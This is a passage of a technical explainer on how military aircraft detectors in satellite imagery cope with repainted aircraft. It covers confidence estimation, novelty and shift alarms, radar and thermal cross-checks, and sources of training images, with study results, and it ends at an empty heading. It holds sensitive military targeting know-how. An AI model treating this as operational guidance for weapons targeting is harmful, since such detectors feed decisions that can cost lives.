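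In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a much wider gap between confidence and accuracy in a test of an experimental target recogniser. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right perhaps 25% of the time, but, in Simpson's words, "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

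Simpson blamed the training data. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of targets had all changed, but the account mentions no change of paint. It also doesn't give the number of images or explain how the program calculated its confidence. The test shows that a military recogniser can be badly overconfident on unfamiliar images, but it doesn't measure the effect of a repaint. Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", although Simpson was describing a test.

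### Estimating accuracy without labels

All of these measurements need labels, but a user may have thousands of new images and nobody to label them. Several methods estimate accuracy from a model's output alone.

The simplest way to estimate accuracy is to average the confidence scores. For the 120 boxes on striped F-16s, this gives 81%, but the true accuracy is 70%. According to Simpson, the same method would have given about 90% for a program that was right 25% of the time.

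Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* why such estimates tend to be too high. Averaging confidence amounts to comparing the model's output probabilities with the labels it predicted. Those labels are closer to the probabilities than any others, so the method always gives the smallest error the probabilities allow.

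They then trained eight detectors on radar recordings of ships and buoys and tested each on 70 recordings from other times, when the sea was often rougher or calmer. When each level of true error was weighted equally, estimates based on average confidence were off by 32 points. The estimates were least accurate where the detector performed worst, which is when a user most needs a warning.

The new method compares the model's output with the proportions of each class in the training data, and it was off by only 2 points. With five classes instead of two, it was off by 6 points, while average confidence was off by 38. For example, suppose 30% of the aircraft in the training images were F-16s, but the detector now labels only 12% of aircraft "F-16". If the real mix hasn't changed, at least 18% of the labels must be wrong. However, the share would also fall if a squadron of F-16s had flown to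 another base. The method assumes that such changes are small, which is reasonable for repeated radar recordings of the same stretch of sea but risky for an airfield.

Other methods depend on different assumptions:

- **Comparing two models.** If two models often disagree, at least one of them must often be wrong. But Zang and colleagues warn that models with the same training data tend to make the same mistakes, and two detectors trained on grey F-16s may both miss the striped ones.
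- **Adding an outside model.** *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the model's predictions with those of a foundation model, which learned from other data. This helps if the foundation model recognises the new paint, but large vision-language models also failed on the optimised surfaces made by Fang and colleagues.
- **Reweighting old results.** *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes methods that give more weight to labelled images resembling the new ones. If no labelled image shows a striped aircraft, there is nothing suitable to weight.
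- **Correcting each class separately.** Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, calibrate confidence class by class, because models can be more overconfident about some classes than others. A correction for "F-16" fitted on grey aircraft may still be wrong for striped ones.

Most of this work concerns classifiers, which give one answer per image. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the first such method for object detectors in *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments*. They run the detector twice on each image, the second time with some of its internal features randomly set to zero, and measure how far the boxes move. Steadier boxes usually go with a higher mAP. To estimate mAP from steadiness, they fit a straight line to results from labelled images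 they have altered in various ways. On ten collections of vehicle images, their estimates for one detector were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 4.5 for the next-best method.

Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, estimate a detector's mAP from the duplicate boxes it normally discards. A detection is probably right if many confident duplicates surround the final box, and probably wrong if the final box has low confidence and closely matches duplicates with even lower confidence. They tested this and earlier methods on four detectors, each with a single class. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in the estimated mAP, in points.

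| Method | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 9.3 | 6.0 |
| Box stability (Yang and colleagues) | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Duplicate boxes (Yoo and colleagues) | 4.6 | 3.6 |

An error of 5 points would be small enough to reveal a 30-point loss, but the accuracy of these methods depends on the images used to fit the line. With one vehicle detector, the box-stability method had an error of 3.1 points when Yoo and colleagues fitted it on images with altered brightness, sharpness and rotation, and 13.5 points when they fitted it on images with noise, fog and similar damage. The error of their own method rose from 3.0 to 6.6 points. Neither set of images included repainted vehicles.

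Repaints are also likely to cause the failures that these methods detect least well. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when a detector misses most objects, because there are too few boxes to compare. If a detector draws a steady, confident box around a striped F-16 and labels it "Mirage 2000", the box will look reliable by either method. Yang and colleagues found their method less accurate with two classes than with one, and said that using it with many classes needs more research.

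Becker and colleagues' monitor estimates recall and precision at every threshold from a single unlabelled image. It was trained on photographs degraded across the whole frame, and its input is a summary of the detector's features over the whole image. A striped fighter covering 50 by 33 pixels of a large satellite image may hardly change that summary.

With any method, the same output can have different causes. If a detector detects 12 F-16s at a base where it used to detect 20, the other eight may be in the air or on the apron in new paint. Users can check whether it is missing repainted aircraft by labelling a small random sample of images. If the sample contains 100 striped aircraft and recall is 60%, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about ± 10 percentage points, or somewhat wider if the aircraft come from only a few airfields. The labellers have to search whole images, not just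 the detector's boxes, to count the aircraft it missed.

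## Noticing a new appearance during use

An air force can repaint its aircraft without warning, but two kinds of alarm can help a detector's user notice. A novelty alarm scores each aircraft separately and flags any that look unfamiliar, so it can catch a striped F-16 the first time one appears. A shift alarm compares a batch of recent images with older ones and flags differences. It can pick up a gradual change, such as a fleet's paint fading, but it needs many images because, as Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) point out in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, one strange image may only be a rare event.

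### Scoring a single aircraft

The simplest novelty alarm flags every box with a low confidence score, say below 0.7. In the toy example of the repainted Tu-95, this would flag the correctly labelled aircraft that scored 0.57, but not the one the detector labelled "Tu-160" with a confidence of 0.88. It also can't flag an aircraft the detector didn't box.

Some detectors draw boxes marked "unknown" around objects outside their known classes. The detector in *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* (2026) found tennis courts, vehicles and windmills that an earlier method had missed. Those objects belonged to new classes, so the result doesn't show that such a detector would find a known aircraft in new paint.

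Another kind of novelty alarm uses an embedding, a list of numbers for each image, arranged so that similar images lie close together. Saeed and colleagues built one for aircraft in satellite images. They trained a network on three images at a time: an anchor, another image of the same type and an image of a different type. The network learned by reducing this quantity, where *d* is the distance between two embeddings:

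max(0, *d*(anchor, same type) − *d*(anchor, different type) + 1)

The triplet loss reaches zero once the image of a different type is at least one unit farther from the anchor image than the image of the same type. The researchers then stored the embeddings of five images of each known type. For each new image, they averaged the distances to the five nearest stored embeddings. If the average was above a threshold, they labelled the aircraft "novel". Otherwise, they assigned it the most common type among those five.

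They tested this on 16 types that the network had not seen in training, storing examples of 13 and treating the other three as novel. The best of four networks had an F1 score of 0.936 for separating known from novel aircraft and 0.861 for naming the type. For the novel aircraft alone, F1 was only about 0.72. Thresholds did not always work as well on new aircraft. One network separated known from novel aircraft well on the images used to set its threshold, but its distances changed on the test aircraft and its F1 score was 0.83.

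In this study, "novel" meant an aircraft type not seen in training. The researchers did not vary or label paint, so the results don't show how far from grey F-16s the embedding would place a striped one. If every F-16 in training was grey, the network may have used that colour to group them. Developers could discourage this by training on pairs of F-16s in different paint schemes, labelled as the same type. That should make the embedding more useful for identifying types but less useful for noticing new paint. A team that wants both could train a second embedding to group aircraft by paint scheme, regardless of type.

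### Comparing batches of images

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is a common way to detect a shift between old and new images. It takes one number for each aircraft, such as the detector's confidence, and plots the share of aircraft below each value, once for old images and once for new ones. The result is the largest gap between the two curves.

Suppose that 20% of grey F-16s score below 0.8, compared with 55% of striped ones, and that this gap of 0.35 is the largest between the two curves. With many old images and *n* new ones, a gap larger than about 1.36 / √*n* would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If all the new aircraft have stripes, about 15 new images are enough to reveal the change. If only one in ten does, the gap shrinks to 0.035 and the test requires about 1,500.

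*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) found a similar pattern with small photographs and handwritten digits altered by noise, rotation and other changes. The best method it tested ran a KS test on each of a classifier's output probabilities. The table shows how often this method detected a change.

| Share of images altered | With 50 images | With 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 66% |
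| 50% | 52% | 85% |
| 100% | 61% | 86% |

They suggest that an alarm for individual images may suit changes that affect only a tenth of the data.

An alarm for shifts in the data can also go off for harmless reasons. In one study, a test flagged the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits as different, apparently because the sixes slanted differently. At an airfield, snow or a visiting squadron could set off the alarm.

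To find out whether a change matters, Rabanser and colleagues train a second model to tell new images from old ones. A person then labels the images this model classifies as new with the highest confidence. If the original classifier gets many of those wrong, the change is harmful. The same images would show an analyst what has changed.

With a batch test, the user has to wait for the batch to fill, whereas a running test updates after every image. Luo and colleagues trained a small network to look at one old and one new image and guess which was newer, and kept retraining it as images arrived. If nothing has changed, the network should be right half the time. A score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.46 after each right guess and by 0.54 after each wrong one. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 100. If nothing has changed, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1%. Thirteen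 right guesses in a row from the start are enough to set off the alarm.

One test used pictures from a flight simulator, one from each of a series of taxi runs as evening fell. An alarm for changes in appearance went off after 14 runs on average, compared with 37 and 161 for two older methods. It gave false alarms in 2 of 300 trials without a change.

Another of their experiments is closer to a change of markings. A robot had to steer towards a docking target, and the researchers added a white strip to the target after each run. The alarm went off at run 21, and the robot failed at run 30. The older methods gave no warning before the failure. This was a single demonstration with one target.

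The method would work less well if an air force repainted only a few aircraft. With these settings, the score tends to grow only if more than 62% of the guesses are right. If 10% of the aircraft have new paint and the network recognises all of them, it is right only 55% of the time, because it still has to guess on the rest. The alarm would then usually not go off. A more sensitive setting could detect the change, but only after about 900 aircraft.

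The 1% limit also depends on the images being independent, so ten aircraft in one satellite image should not count as ten independent images. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) describes another running test, which tracks how uncertain a classifier is and needs only 20 to 50 ordinary images for comparison.

### A comparison on aerial images

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) compared both kinds of alarm on aerial photographs. They trained three classifiers on one collection of scenes and ran them on two others, keeping only the kinds of scene that the collections had in common. As with a repaint, the correct labels stayed the same while the images looked different.

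All three classifiers got worse. On the UCMerced collection, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%, and a vision transformer's fell from 99% to 91%. The drops were smaller on the other collection, AID.

The researchers ran eight batch tests from two free software packages, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, on windows of 16, 32 or 64 images. With the ResNet-18 classifier and the UCMerced image collection, larger windows generally gave higher detection rates. The Cramér–von Mises test, which measures the whole gap between the two curves rather than only its largest point, did well even with 16 images. A test based on Hellinger distance, another measure of difference, did poorly with small windows. The same test could do better or worse with another classifier or image collection.

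These windows were an easy case because every image in them came from the new collection. The detection rate also counts only windows with a real change, so a test that always raised an alarm would score 100%.

The researchers also tested six alarms for single images, from a package called PyTorch-OOD. The results are for ResNet-18 and UCMerced.

| Alarm | What it measures | AUROC | FPR95 | Computing time per image |
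|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Highest class probability | 0.724 | 0.830 | 0.25 ms |
| MaxLogit | Highest raw class score | 0.726 | 0.834 | 0.15 ms |
| Mahalanobis | Distance from the training images | 0.773 | 0.854 | 3.7 ms |
| NCI | How closely features fit a class | 0.726 | 0.880 | 0.67 ms |
| ReAct | Class scores after capping extreme features | 0.732 | 0.839 | 0.69 ms |
| ASH | Class scores after removing weak features | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.99 ms |

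AUROC is the chance that an alarm rates a random changed image as less familiar than a random ordinary one. A perfect alarm scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) defines FPR95 as the share of changed images that an alarm misses when it correctly passes 95% of ordinary ones. MSP's FPR95 of 83% is poor by this definition, since it means MSP catches only 17% of changed images while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary ones. Some researchers reverse the roles of the changed and ordinary images. The same figure would then mean that MSP flags 83% of ordinary images when it catches 95% of changed ones, which is also poor.

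Batch tests generally detected the change better but took longer to compute. Almansour and Tonguz measured only the alarm's own computing time, not the time needed to run the classifier or, for batch tests, to collect the images. Collecting satellite images would take far longer than the computing. If a satellite photographs eight F-16s a day at a base, a window of 16 images takes two days to fill and a window of 64 takes eight days. Single-image alarms avoid this wait but, judging by these results, would miss many changes or raise many false alarms.

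### New paint or a new type

Researchers usually design novelty alarms to flag only new classes. *COOkeD* (2025) explains that such an alarm should treat a known class as familiar even if it looks different, because the classifier should still recognise it. An alarm working as intended would flag a new type of bomber but ignore a striped F-16.

A changed appearance often sets off these alarms more readily than a new class does. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tested nine alarms on photographs of new classes and sketches of known ones. AUROC ranged from 0.26 to 0.46, so every alarm usually rated the sketch as less familiar than the new class. When the researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier still named it correctly with 98% confidence, but three of the alarms rated it as much less familiar than before. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution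 Detection* (2024) also found that changes in appearance interfere with these alarms.

The best choice of alarm depends on the kind of change. In *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, Techapanurak and Okatani (2021) tested alarms on dog breeds that a pretrained network had not learned during fine-tuning. The Mahalanobis alarm had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.89 for confidence and 0.94 for an alarm that measures the angle between embeddings. They warn that the Mahalanobis alarm can flag images that the network classifies correctly. This is a fault when the alarm is meant to warn of lost accuracy, but it could be useful for detecting new paint. The Mahalanobis alarm also had the highest AUROC in the aerial comparison, where only the appearance had changed.

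A user can tell new paint from a new type by checking the airframe separately from its surface. Software can measure the length and wingspan, trace the outline and compare all three with records of known types. At 0.3 m per pixel, an error of one pixel at each end changes a length by up to 0.6 m. That is accurate enough to tell an F-16 from a Tu-95, but may not be enough to tell an F-16 from a Mirage 2000, since they differ by less than a metre in both length and wingspan. Their outlines differ more, because the Mirage has a triangular wing and lacks the F-16's horizontal tail surfaces. The shadow can also help, since paint doesn't change its shape.

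The software then compares the colours and pattern inside the outline with stored images of the matching type. If the colours of other aircraft in the same image have shifted in a similar way, the cause may be the light rather than new paint.

| Airframe | Surface | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the F-16 | Familiar | An ordinary F-16 |
| Matches the F-16 | Unfamiliar | An F-16 in new paint or markings |
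| Matches the F-16, but the detector's label is "Mirage 2000" | Either | The detector has probably given the wrong type |
| Matches no known type | Either | A new type, a modified aircraft or a known one under covers |

An analyst should review every case except ordinary F-16s that the detector has labelled correctly. This review can catch wrong labels given with high confidence, which an alarm based on confidence would miss. Aircraft that the analyst confirms can also become new training examples.

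The airframe check can also fail. Tyres and nets placed on an aircraft can change its outline, and bold stripes can make software trace it incorrectly. A Tu-160 can swing its wings back, so its wingspan varies. No public study appears to have tested this combination of checks on repainted aircraft, so a team would need to try it on matched pairs first.

### Looking for the pattern itself

A conspicuous pattern may be easier to detect than the aircraft underneath. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) digitally added ten patches to satellite images from the RarePlanes dataset. Other researchers had optimised these patches to hide people or aircraft. A detector trained to find the patches had an F1 score of 0.999 on 1,029 test images.

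That test used the same ten patches for training and testing, so it shows only that a detector can find patterns it was trained on. Van Etten then made 24 new patches for vehicles in drone images and trained a detector on ten of them. Its average F1 score for all 24 was 0.68, compared with 0.55 for the original detector on vehicles without patches. It scored above 0.8 on several patches outside its training set, but only 0.13 and 0.12 on two black-and-white ones. Van Etten suggests that these two differed too much from the training patches.

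A pattern detector could therefore help once a team has examples of the new stripes. It could even find a striped aircraft that the main detector misses. But it might miss the first black and white stripes, as happened with those two patches, and it would be little use against a plain grey repaint. Both of Van Etten's tests were digital, so they leave out the effects of printing, glare and dirt.

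### Checking with thermal and radar images

Thermal cameras record heat radiation, which depends mainly on a surface's temperature and material, so a thermal detector may recognise an aircraft whose new paint confuses a visible-light detector. Paint can still show in thermal images, because dark stripes absorb more sunlight than white ones and become warmer. This difference should be smaller at night, so users should test the detector by day and by night.

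Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes. Ordinary paint has little effect on the echoes, so a radar classification of "F-16" is useful evidence when a camera-based detector labels the same aircraft "Mirage 2000". Radar-absorbing coatings and metal objects on the wings do affect the echoes.

However, radar classifiers have trouble with other changes. In *Generalization in deep learning-based aircraft classification for SAR imagery*, Pulella, Sica and colleagues (2024) used 60 radar images of five airports, showing 1,614 aircraft of four types. They trained several networks and tested them under familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The table gives F1 scores for recognising one of the aircraft types.

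| Test conditions | Simple network | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 97% | 99% |
| An airport not in the training images | 82% | 92% |
| Radar angles not in the training images | 57% | 79% |
| Winter, mostly with snow | 67% | 68% |

The angle and winter tests used only a few images from one airport, so those figures are rough. The researchers concluded that the way the radar views an aircraft affects performance more than the aircraft's shape does. They also suspect that the networks learned to associate aircraft types with parking spots, because aircraft often return to the same place. Such a network could report the type that usually parks in a spot even when a different type is there.

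If radar and camera results differ, new paint is only one possible cause. Snow or an unfamiliar radar angle could also explain the difference. Satellites rarely take both images at the same moment, so another aircraft may have taken the spot in between. An analyst should check the image times and radar angle before concluding that the paint has changed.

### When new paint is rare

Even a fairly accurate novelty alarm produces mostly false alerts if few aircraft have new paint. For example, if a user's images show 10,000 aircraft, 50 of them with a new scheme, an alarm that catches 80% of the new schemes and wrongly flags 5% of the other aircraft would produce 40 correct alerts and about 500 false ones.

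| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scheme | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Familiar scheme | about 498 | about 9,452 | 9,950 |
| Total | about 538 | about 9,462 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 538 alerts, about one in 13, are correct. An analyst spending two minutes on each alert would need about 18 hours to check them all. For half the alerts to be correct at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.4%.

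Even these assumptions may be optimistic. If FPR95 has its usual meaning, the single-image alarms in the aerial comparison caught only 12% to 17% of changed images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. They would find six to nine of the 50 repainted aircraft and still produce about 498 false alerts.

The threshold should reflect how rare repainted aircraft are. Saeed and colleagues used the Youden index, which picks the threshold with the largest difference between the share of novel aircraft caught and the share of known ones wrongly flagged. Suppose one threshold catches 85% and wrongly flags 10%, while another catches 70% and wrongly flags 2%. The differences are 75 and 68 points, so the index favours the first. But with 50 repainted aircraft, the first threshold finds only seven or eight more of them than the second and adds about 800 false alerts.

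A further check can remove many false alerts. If an airframe or radar check keeps 80% of 40 true alerts and 10% of about 500 false ones, 32 true and about 50 false alerts remain, so about two in five are correct. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Snow on the wings could mislead both, and the further check would then remove fewer false alerts.

Fifty striped aircraft among 10,000 would not trigger a shift alarm. In the KS example, they would change the gap so little that the test would need about 600,000 images to detect them. But if all 50 belong to one squadron, a test limited to F-16s at its home base would compare mostly striped aircraft with grey ones and might need only a few dozen images. Users should run separate tests for each type and airfield, with a stricter limit for each test because more tests produce more false alarms by chance.

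Software can also group alerts by place and appearance. Aircraft in the same new scheme should look alike and often share a base, while false alerts from shadows, snow or poor focus are likely to be more varied. An analyst who first checks one or two aircraft from each large group may find the new scheme within minutes.

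## Obtaining images of the new appearance

Once an analyst has confirmed a new paint scheme, the developers need training images that show it. They can label new photographs of the repainted aircraft, render 3D models in the new paint, or edit photographs of aircraft in the old paint. Before any new scheme appears, they can also vary colours and textures at random during training so that the detector depends less on any one paint scheme. The times in this table are rough estimates for a small team.

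| Source | Main cost | Speed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs | Waiting for the aircraft to appear, then labelling | Days to months | Too few aircraft and airfields |
| 3D renders | Building models of aircraft and airfields | Weeks for a new model, hours to repaint an existing one | Images that don't look like photographs |
| Generative edits | Computing time and checking | Hours to days | Altered airframes, implausible markings, traces of editing |
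| Random variation | Almost none | Immediate | Variation unlike the real change |

### New photographs

Photographs of the repainted aircraft make the best training images because they show the paint as the user's own sensor records it, including dirt and glare. However, it is hard to get enough variety. Suppose an air force keeps twelve striped F-16s at one base, and a satellite takes a clear picture every other day, with eight of the aircraft outside each time. After a month, the team has 15 pictures containing 120 views of striped aircraft, which one person could label in an hour at 30 seconds per view. But the views all show the same twelve aircraft on the same concrete, and the detector could learn to associate that concrete with F-16s.

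The collection will also lack the hardest cases if labellers look only at aircraft that the detector or novelty alarm flagged. They should search whole images, as in testing.

Labellers also have to identify the type correctly in unfamiliar paint. For the RarePlanes satellite images, Shermeyer and colleagues had a professional service mark the nose, tail and both wings of each aircraft, with two rounds of checks. Specialists then labelled features such as wing shape. The four marked points give the aircraft's length and wingspan, which a team could compare with the type's known dimensions before accepting a label.

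### Rendered aircraft

With a 3D model, a developer can repaint an aircraft by replacing the image wrapped around its surface. *Synthetic Data and Hierarchical Object Detection* (2021), from the satellite company Maxar, points out that the light and the camera can be set at any angle. Because the software places each aircraft in the scene, its position is already known and nobody has to draw a box around it.

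Most of the work in simulating images comes before the first one is produced. *RarePlanes Soar Higher* (2023) describes a typical process that starts with a 3D simulation, adapts it to look more like real images and may add environmental effects and a simulated sensor. For RarePlanes, the company AI.Reverie rebuilt 15 real locations from map data and overhead images, then used a game engine to add aircraft and vary the weather, vegetation, sunlight and viewing angle. This produced 50,000 images with about 630,000 labelled aircraft.

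Detectors trained only on renders did much worse than those trained on real images, especially at telling aircraft apart. The fall in mAP from 73 to 55 described earlier was for a detector that only had to find aircraft. For one that also had to sort civil transports into three sizes, mAP fell from 68 to 36. Shermeyer and colleagues then trained these detectors further on about a tenth of the real training images. This raised mAP to 69 for the first task and 63 for the second, both more than 90% of the scores reached with the full set of real images.

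This is encouraging for a team with few photographs, but the researchers did not report results for a detector trained on that tenth alone, so the renders' contribution is unknown. A tenth of the training images also probably contained around a thousand aircraft, far more examples than most teams would have of a new paint scheme.

*Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 1* describes a later experiment with much rarer aircraft. Van Etten trained detectors on 14 Russian and Chinese military types, with 6 to 236 real training examples of each. Adding renders raised the average F1 score, but it also gave the detectors more training images. For a fairer comparison, Van Etten made the same number of extra images by rotating, shifting and recolouring real images of the rarest aircraft. These worked nearly as well as the renders.

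The best detector used both methods, after a network called CycleGAN had made the renders look more like photographs. Its average F1 was 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best detector trained only on real images. Each figure has an error of about 0.02, and Van Etten ran seven experiments, so the gain of 0.05 is weak evidence of a real improvement.

Some of the rarest types gained much more than the average. Van Etten found that F1 for the MiG-29, which had only six real training examples, rose more than twentyfold with the adapted renders. F1 can't exceed 1, so the earlier score must have been below 0.05, and the detector had almost completely failed on the type. Renders may therefore help most when a team has only a few photographs.

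None of these experiments tested new paint. The simulator's published settings cover weather, light, viewing angle and the mix of aircraft types, but not paint schemes. The results show that a detector can learn to recognise rarely photographed aircraft from renders, but only suggest that it could learn rarely photographed paint schemes the same way.

### Adding camouflage to existing photographs

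The closest test of editing for this purpose is *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, TNO and Radboud University, 2026). It examines whether a detector can learn to recognise camouflaged military vehicles from edited photographs of plain ones.

The training set covered 15 classes of vehicle, with only 24 plain photographs of each, 360 in total. The test set used real photographs of seven classes: the CV90, PzH 2000, M1A2, T-90, Leopard 2, M109 and Fennek. Of the camouflaged test photographs, 93 showed foliage and 141 showed netting. Another 69, covering only four of the seven classes, showed multi-spectral covers, which are meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor.

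Two image editors, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2, added camouflage to the training photographs from written instructions. Each produced 1,080 edited images, three for every original. Another detector drew bounding boxes on the edited images, and people corrected its mistakes. Each edited image kept the class label of its original.

The researchers then took a GroundingDINO detector pretrained on large general collections and trained it further on a mixture of plain and edited images. In the main test, edited images made up a quarter of the mixture, which the researchers achieved by using each plain photograph nine times as often as each edited one.

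They also tried a much cruder method, covering 20% to 40% of each training photograph with parallel black bars. This showed how much a detector improves just from training on partly hidden vehicles. The table gives mAP averaged over three training runs.

| Added to the plain photographs | Plain vehicles | All camouflaged | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
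| Black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Flux edits | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen edits | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Edits from tuned Qwen | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| Edits from tuned Qwen, half of the mixture | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

Qwen's edits raised mAP on camouflaged vehicles by 13 points without lowering it on plain ones. That closes a little under half of the 30-point gap with plain vehicles. Black bars alone raised mAP on camouflaged vehicles by six points, so a large part of the benefit may come from training on partly hidden vehicles rather than from realistic camouflage. Adding bars to the Qwen edits brought no further gain.

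The 13-point gain is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers concentrated on the mixture that scored best on the test photographs. The gain was five points when half the training images were Qwen edits and seven when three-quarters were. With only edited images, the detector did slightly worse than with none.

Multi-spectral covers were harder to imitate than foliage and netting, probably because few of the editors' training images show them. Both editors lowered the detector's score on these covers, Flux by nine points and Qwen by about five, so unrealistic edits can be worse than no edits.

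To improve the edits, Stein and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on real examples using LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Each example paired a photograph of a camouflaged vehicle with a version from which Qwen had removed the camouflage. They had 37 pairs for foliage, 24 for netting and only 14 for multi-spectral covers.

Tuning the editor reversed the loss on multi-spectral covers, but the gain over using no edits was only one point in the main mixture, well within the variation between training runs. The gain was 4.4 points when half of the images were edited, but scores on foliage and netting were lower. Tuning did not help with those two covers, which the untuned editor already drew well. The researchers never trained the detector directly on the 14 photographs, so the study doesn't show whether tuning an editor is a better use of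 them.

### What may not carry over to aircraft

The vehicles in these close-up images were usually still visible but hard to tell apart, so the study is better evidence about identifying a vehicle's type than about detecting the vehicle. In overhead images, a detector could miss a repainted aircraft altogether, and these results don't show how much edited images would help with that.

An F-16 covers only about 50 by 33 pixels in a satellite image at 0.3 m per pixel. Image-editing models usually work on much larger pictures, so a team would have to enlarge the picture of the aircraft, edit it and shrink it again. Editing could add details that no satellite would record. The model's training data probably also contains far fewer overhead pictures of military aircraft than ground-level pictures of vehicles under nets.

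Foliage and netting hide parts of a vehicle, which paint does not, so the results for these covers are a better guide to tyres or nets on an aircraft than to a new paint scheme. Multi-spectral covers are closer to paint because they mostly change the surface and leave the vehicle's shape visible. But untuned editing failed on them, and the 69 test photographs are too few to establish how well tuning works.

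For simple stripes or a plain repaint, a team can avoid most invented details by drawing the new colours with a simple program, as in the example with 200 matched pairs.

### Edits that keep the outline

Some image-editing methods are designed to change an aircraft's appearance while preserving its structure. *Advancing Fine-Grained Classification by Structure and Subject Preserving Augmentation* (Michaeli and Fried, 2024) introduced one such method, SaSPA, and tested it on ground-level photographs of civil aircraft.

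SaSPA first reduces a photograph to a line drawing of its edges. An image generator then makes a new picture that follows those lines and a written description of a scene. The generator doesn't receive the photograph's colours, so it can change the surface, light and background freely. An optional step also gives the generator another photograph of the same type, but this worked slightly less well for aircraft, perhaps because it made the new pictures less varied.

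In one test, the classifier had to tell a Boeing airliner from a similar Airbus. None of the Airbuses in the training photographs stood on grass, and none of the Boeings stood on a road, though both types also appeared against the sky. The test photographs included the missing combinations. The table gives accuracy with only ordinary variations of the training photographs (flips, crops and colour changes) and with three kinds of generated image added.

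| Generated images | Familiar combinations | Missing combinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 10.2% |
| Slight edits | 86.9% | 17.7% |
| Moderate edits | 84.9% | 25.1% |
| SaSPA | 81.9% | 41.5% |

Without generated images, the classifier almost always answered according to the background. SaSPA quadrupled its accuracy on the missing combinations to 41.5%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing between two types. Accuracy on familiar combinations fell by about six percentage points. Across the 707 test photographs, the classifier got about 48 more photographs of missing combinations right and about 35 more of familiar combinations wrong.

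This experiment shows that generated images can weaken a classifier's reliance on a misleading background cue. It didn't test changes in paint, so it doesn't show that SaSPA would make a detector recognise a repainted aircraft.

SaSPA could also redraw the old markings in new colours. Its line drawing includes any sharp change in brightness, so the borders of old stripes and insignia may appear in it along with the wings and engines. A team could avoid this by erasing the lines that belong to the paint, or by taking the line drawing from an unpainted 3D model in the same position.

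The method took Michaeli and Fried about three seconds per image on one graphics card, or half a second with a faster generator. At those speeds, 1,080 images would take between nine and 54 minutes. Larger editors may be much slower, but even a minute per image would add up to only 18 hours.

### Random colours before the repaint

Developers can also vary the paint in images before they know what the next scheme will look like. During training, software can recolour aircraft at random or add patterns to them while keeping the type label the same, so that familiar paint becomes weaker evidence of an aircraft's type.

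The toy score for the Tu-95 shows why recolouring training images might help. In the original images, 69% of the Tu-95s were grey, compared with 15% of everything else, so any other colour contributed about −1.0 to the score. If software recolours half of the Tu-95s at random and makes 15% of those grey, the share of grey Tu-95s falls to 0.5 × 69% + 0.5 × 15% = 42%. Another colour then multiplies the odds by 0.58 / 0.85 = 0.68, which contributes about −0.4. If the other contributions stay the same, a repainted Tu-95 gets a total of 2.0 − 0.4 − 1.5 = 0.1 and a confidence of about 0.53, instead of 0.38. This is slightly above a threshold of 0.5, so the detector would find the aircraft.

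Real results are less clear. Every detector in the camouflage study, including the one that lost 30 points, had already trained with random colour and brightness changes. These changes usually affect the whole picture, so a grey aircraft on grey concrete may still match its surroundings. They also don't add stripes or hide parts of the aircraft. Recolouring only the aircraft should prepare a detector better for a repaint, but it requires a mask of the aircraft's outline in each training image.

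To add more variation, Michaeli and Fried asked for half of their generated images in the style of painters such as van Gogh or Monet. With line drawings as the only other guide, this raised accuracy on aircraft from 85.7% to 86.2%. It didn't improve accuracy on birds, perhaps because colour helps to distinguish bird species. The aircraft test used ordinary photographs, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle a new livery.

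Random colour variation is easy enough to include in any detector's training, but it can't replace images of the actual scheme. A detector trained on random colours may still fail to recognise an aircraft with bold stripes across its wings.

### How many images are enough

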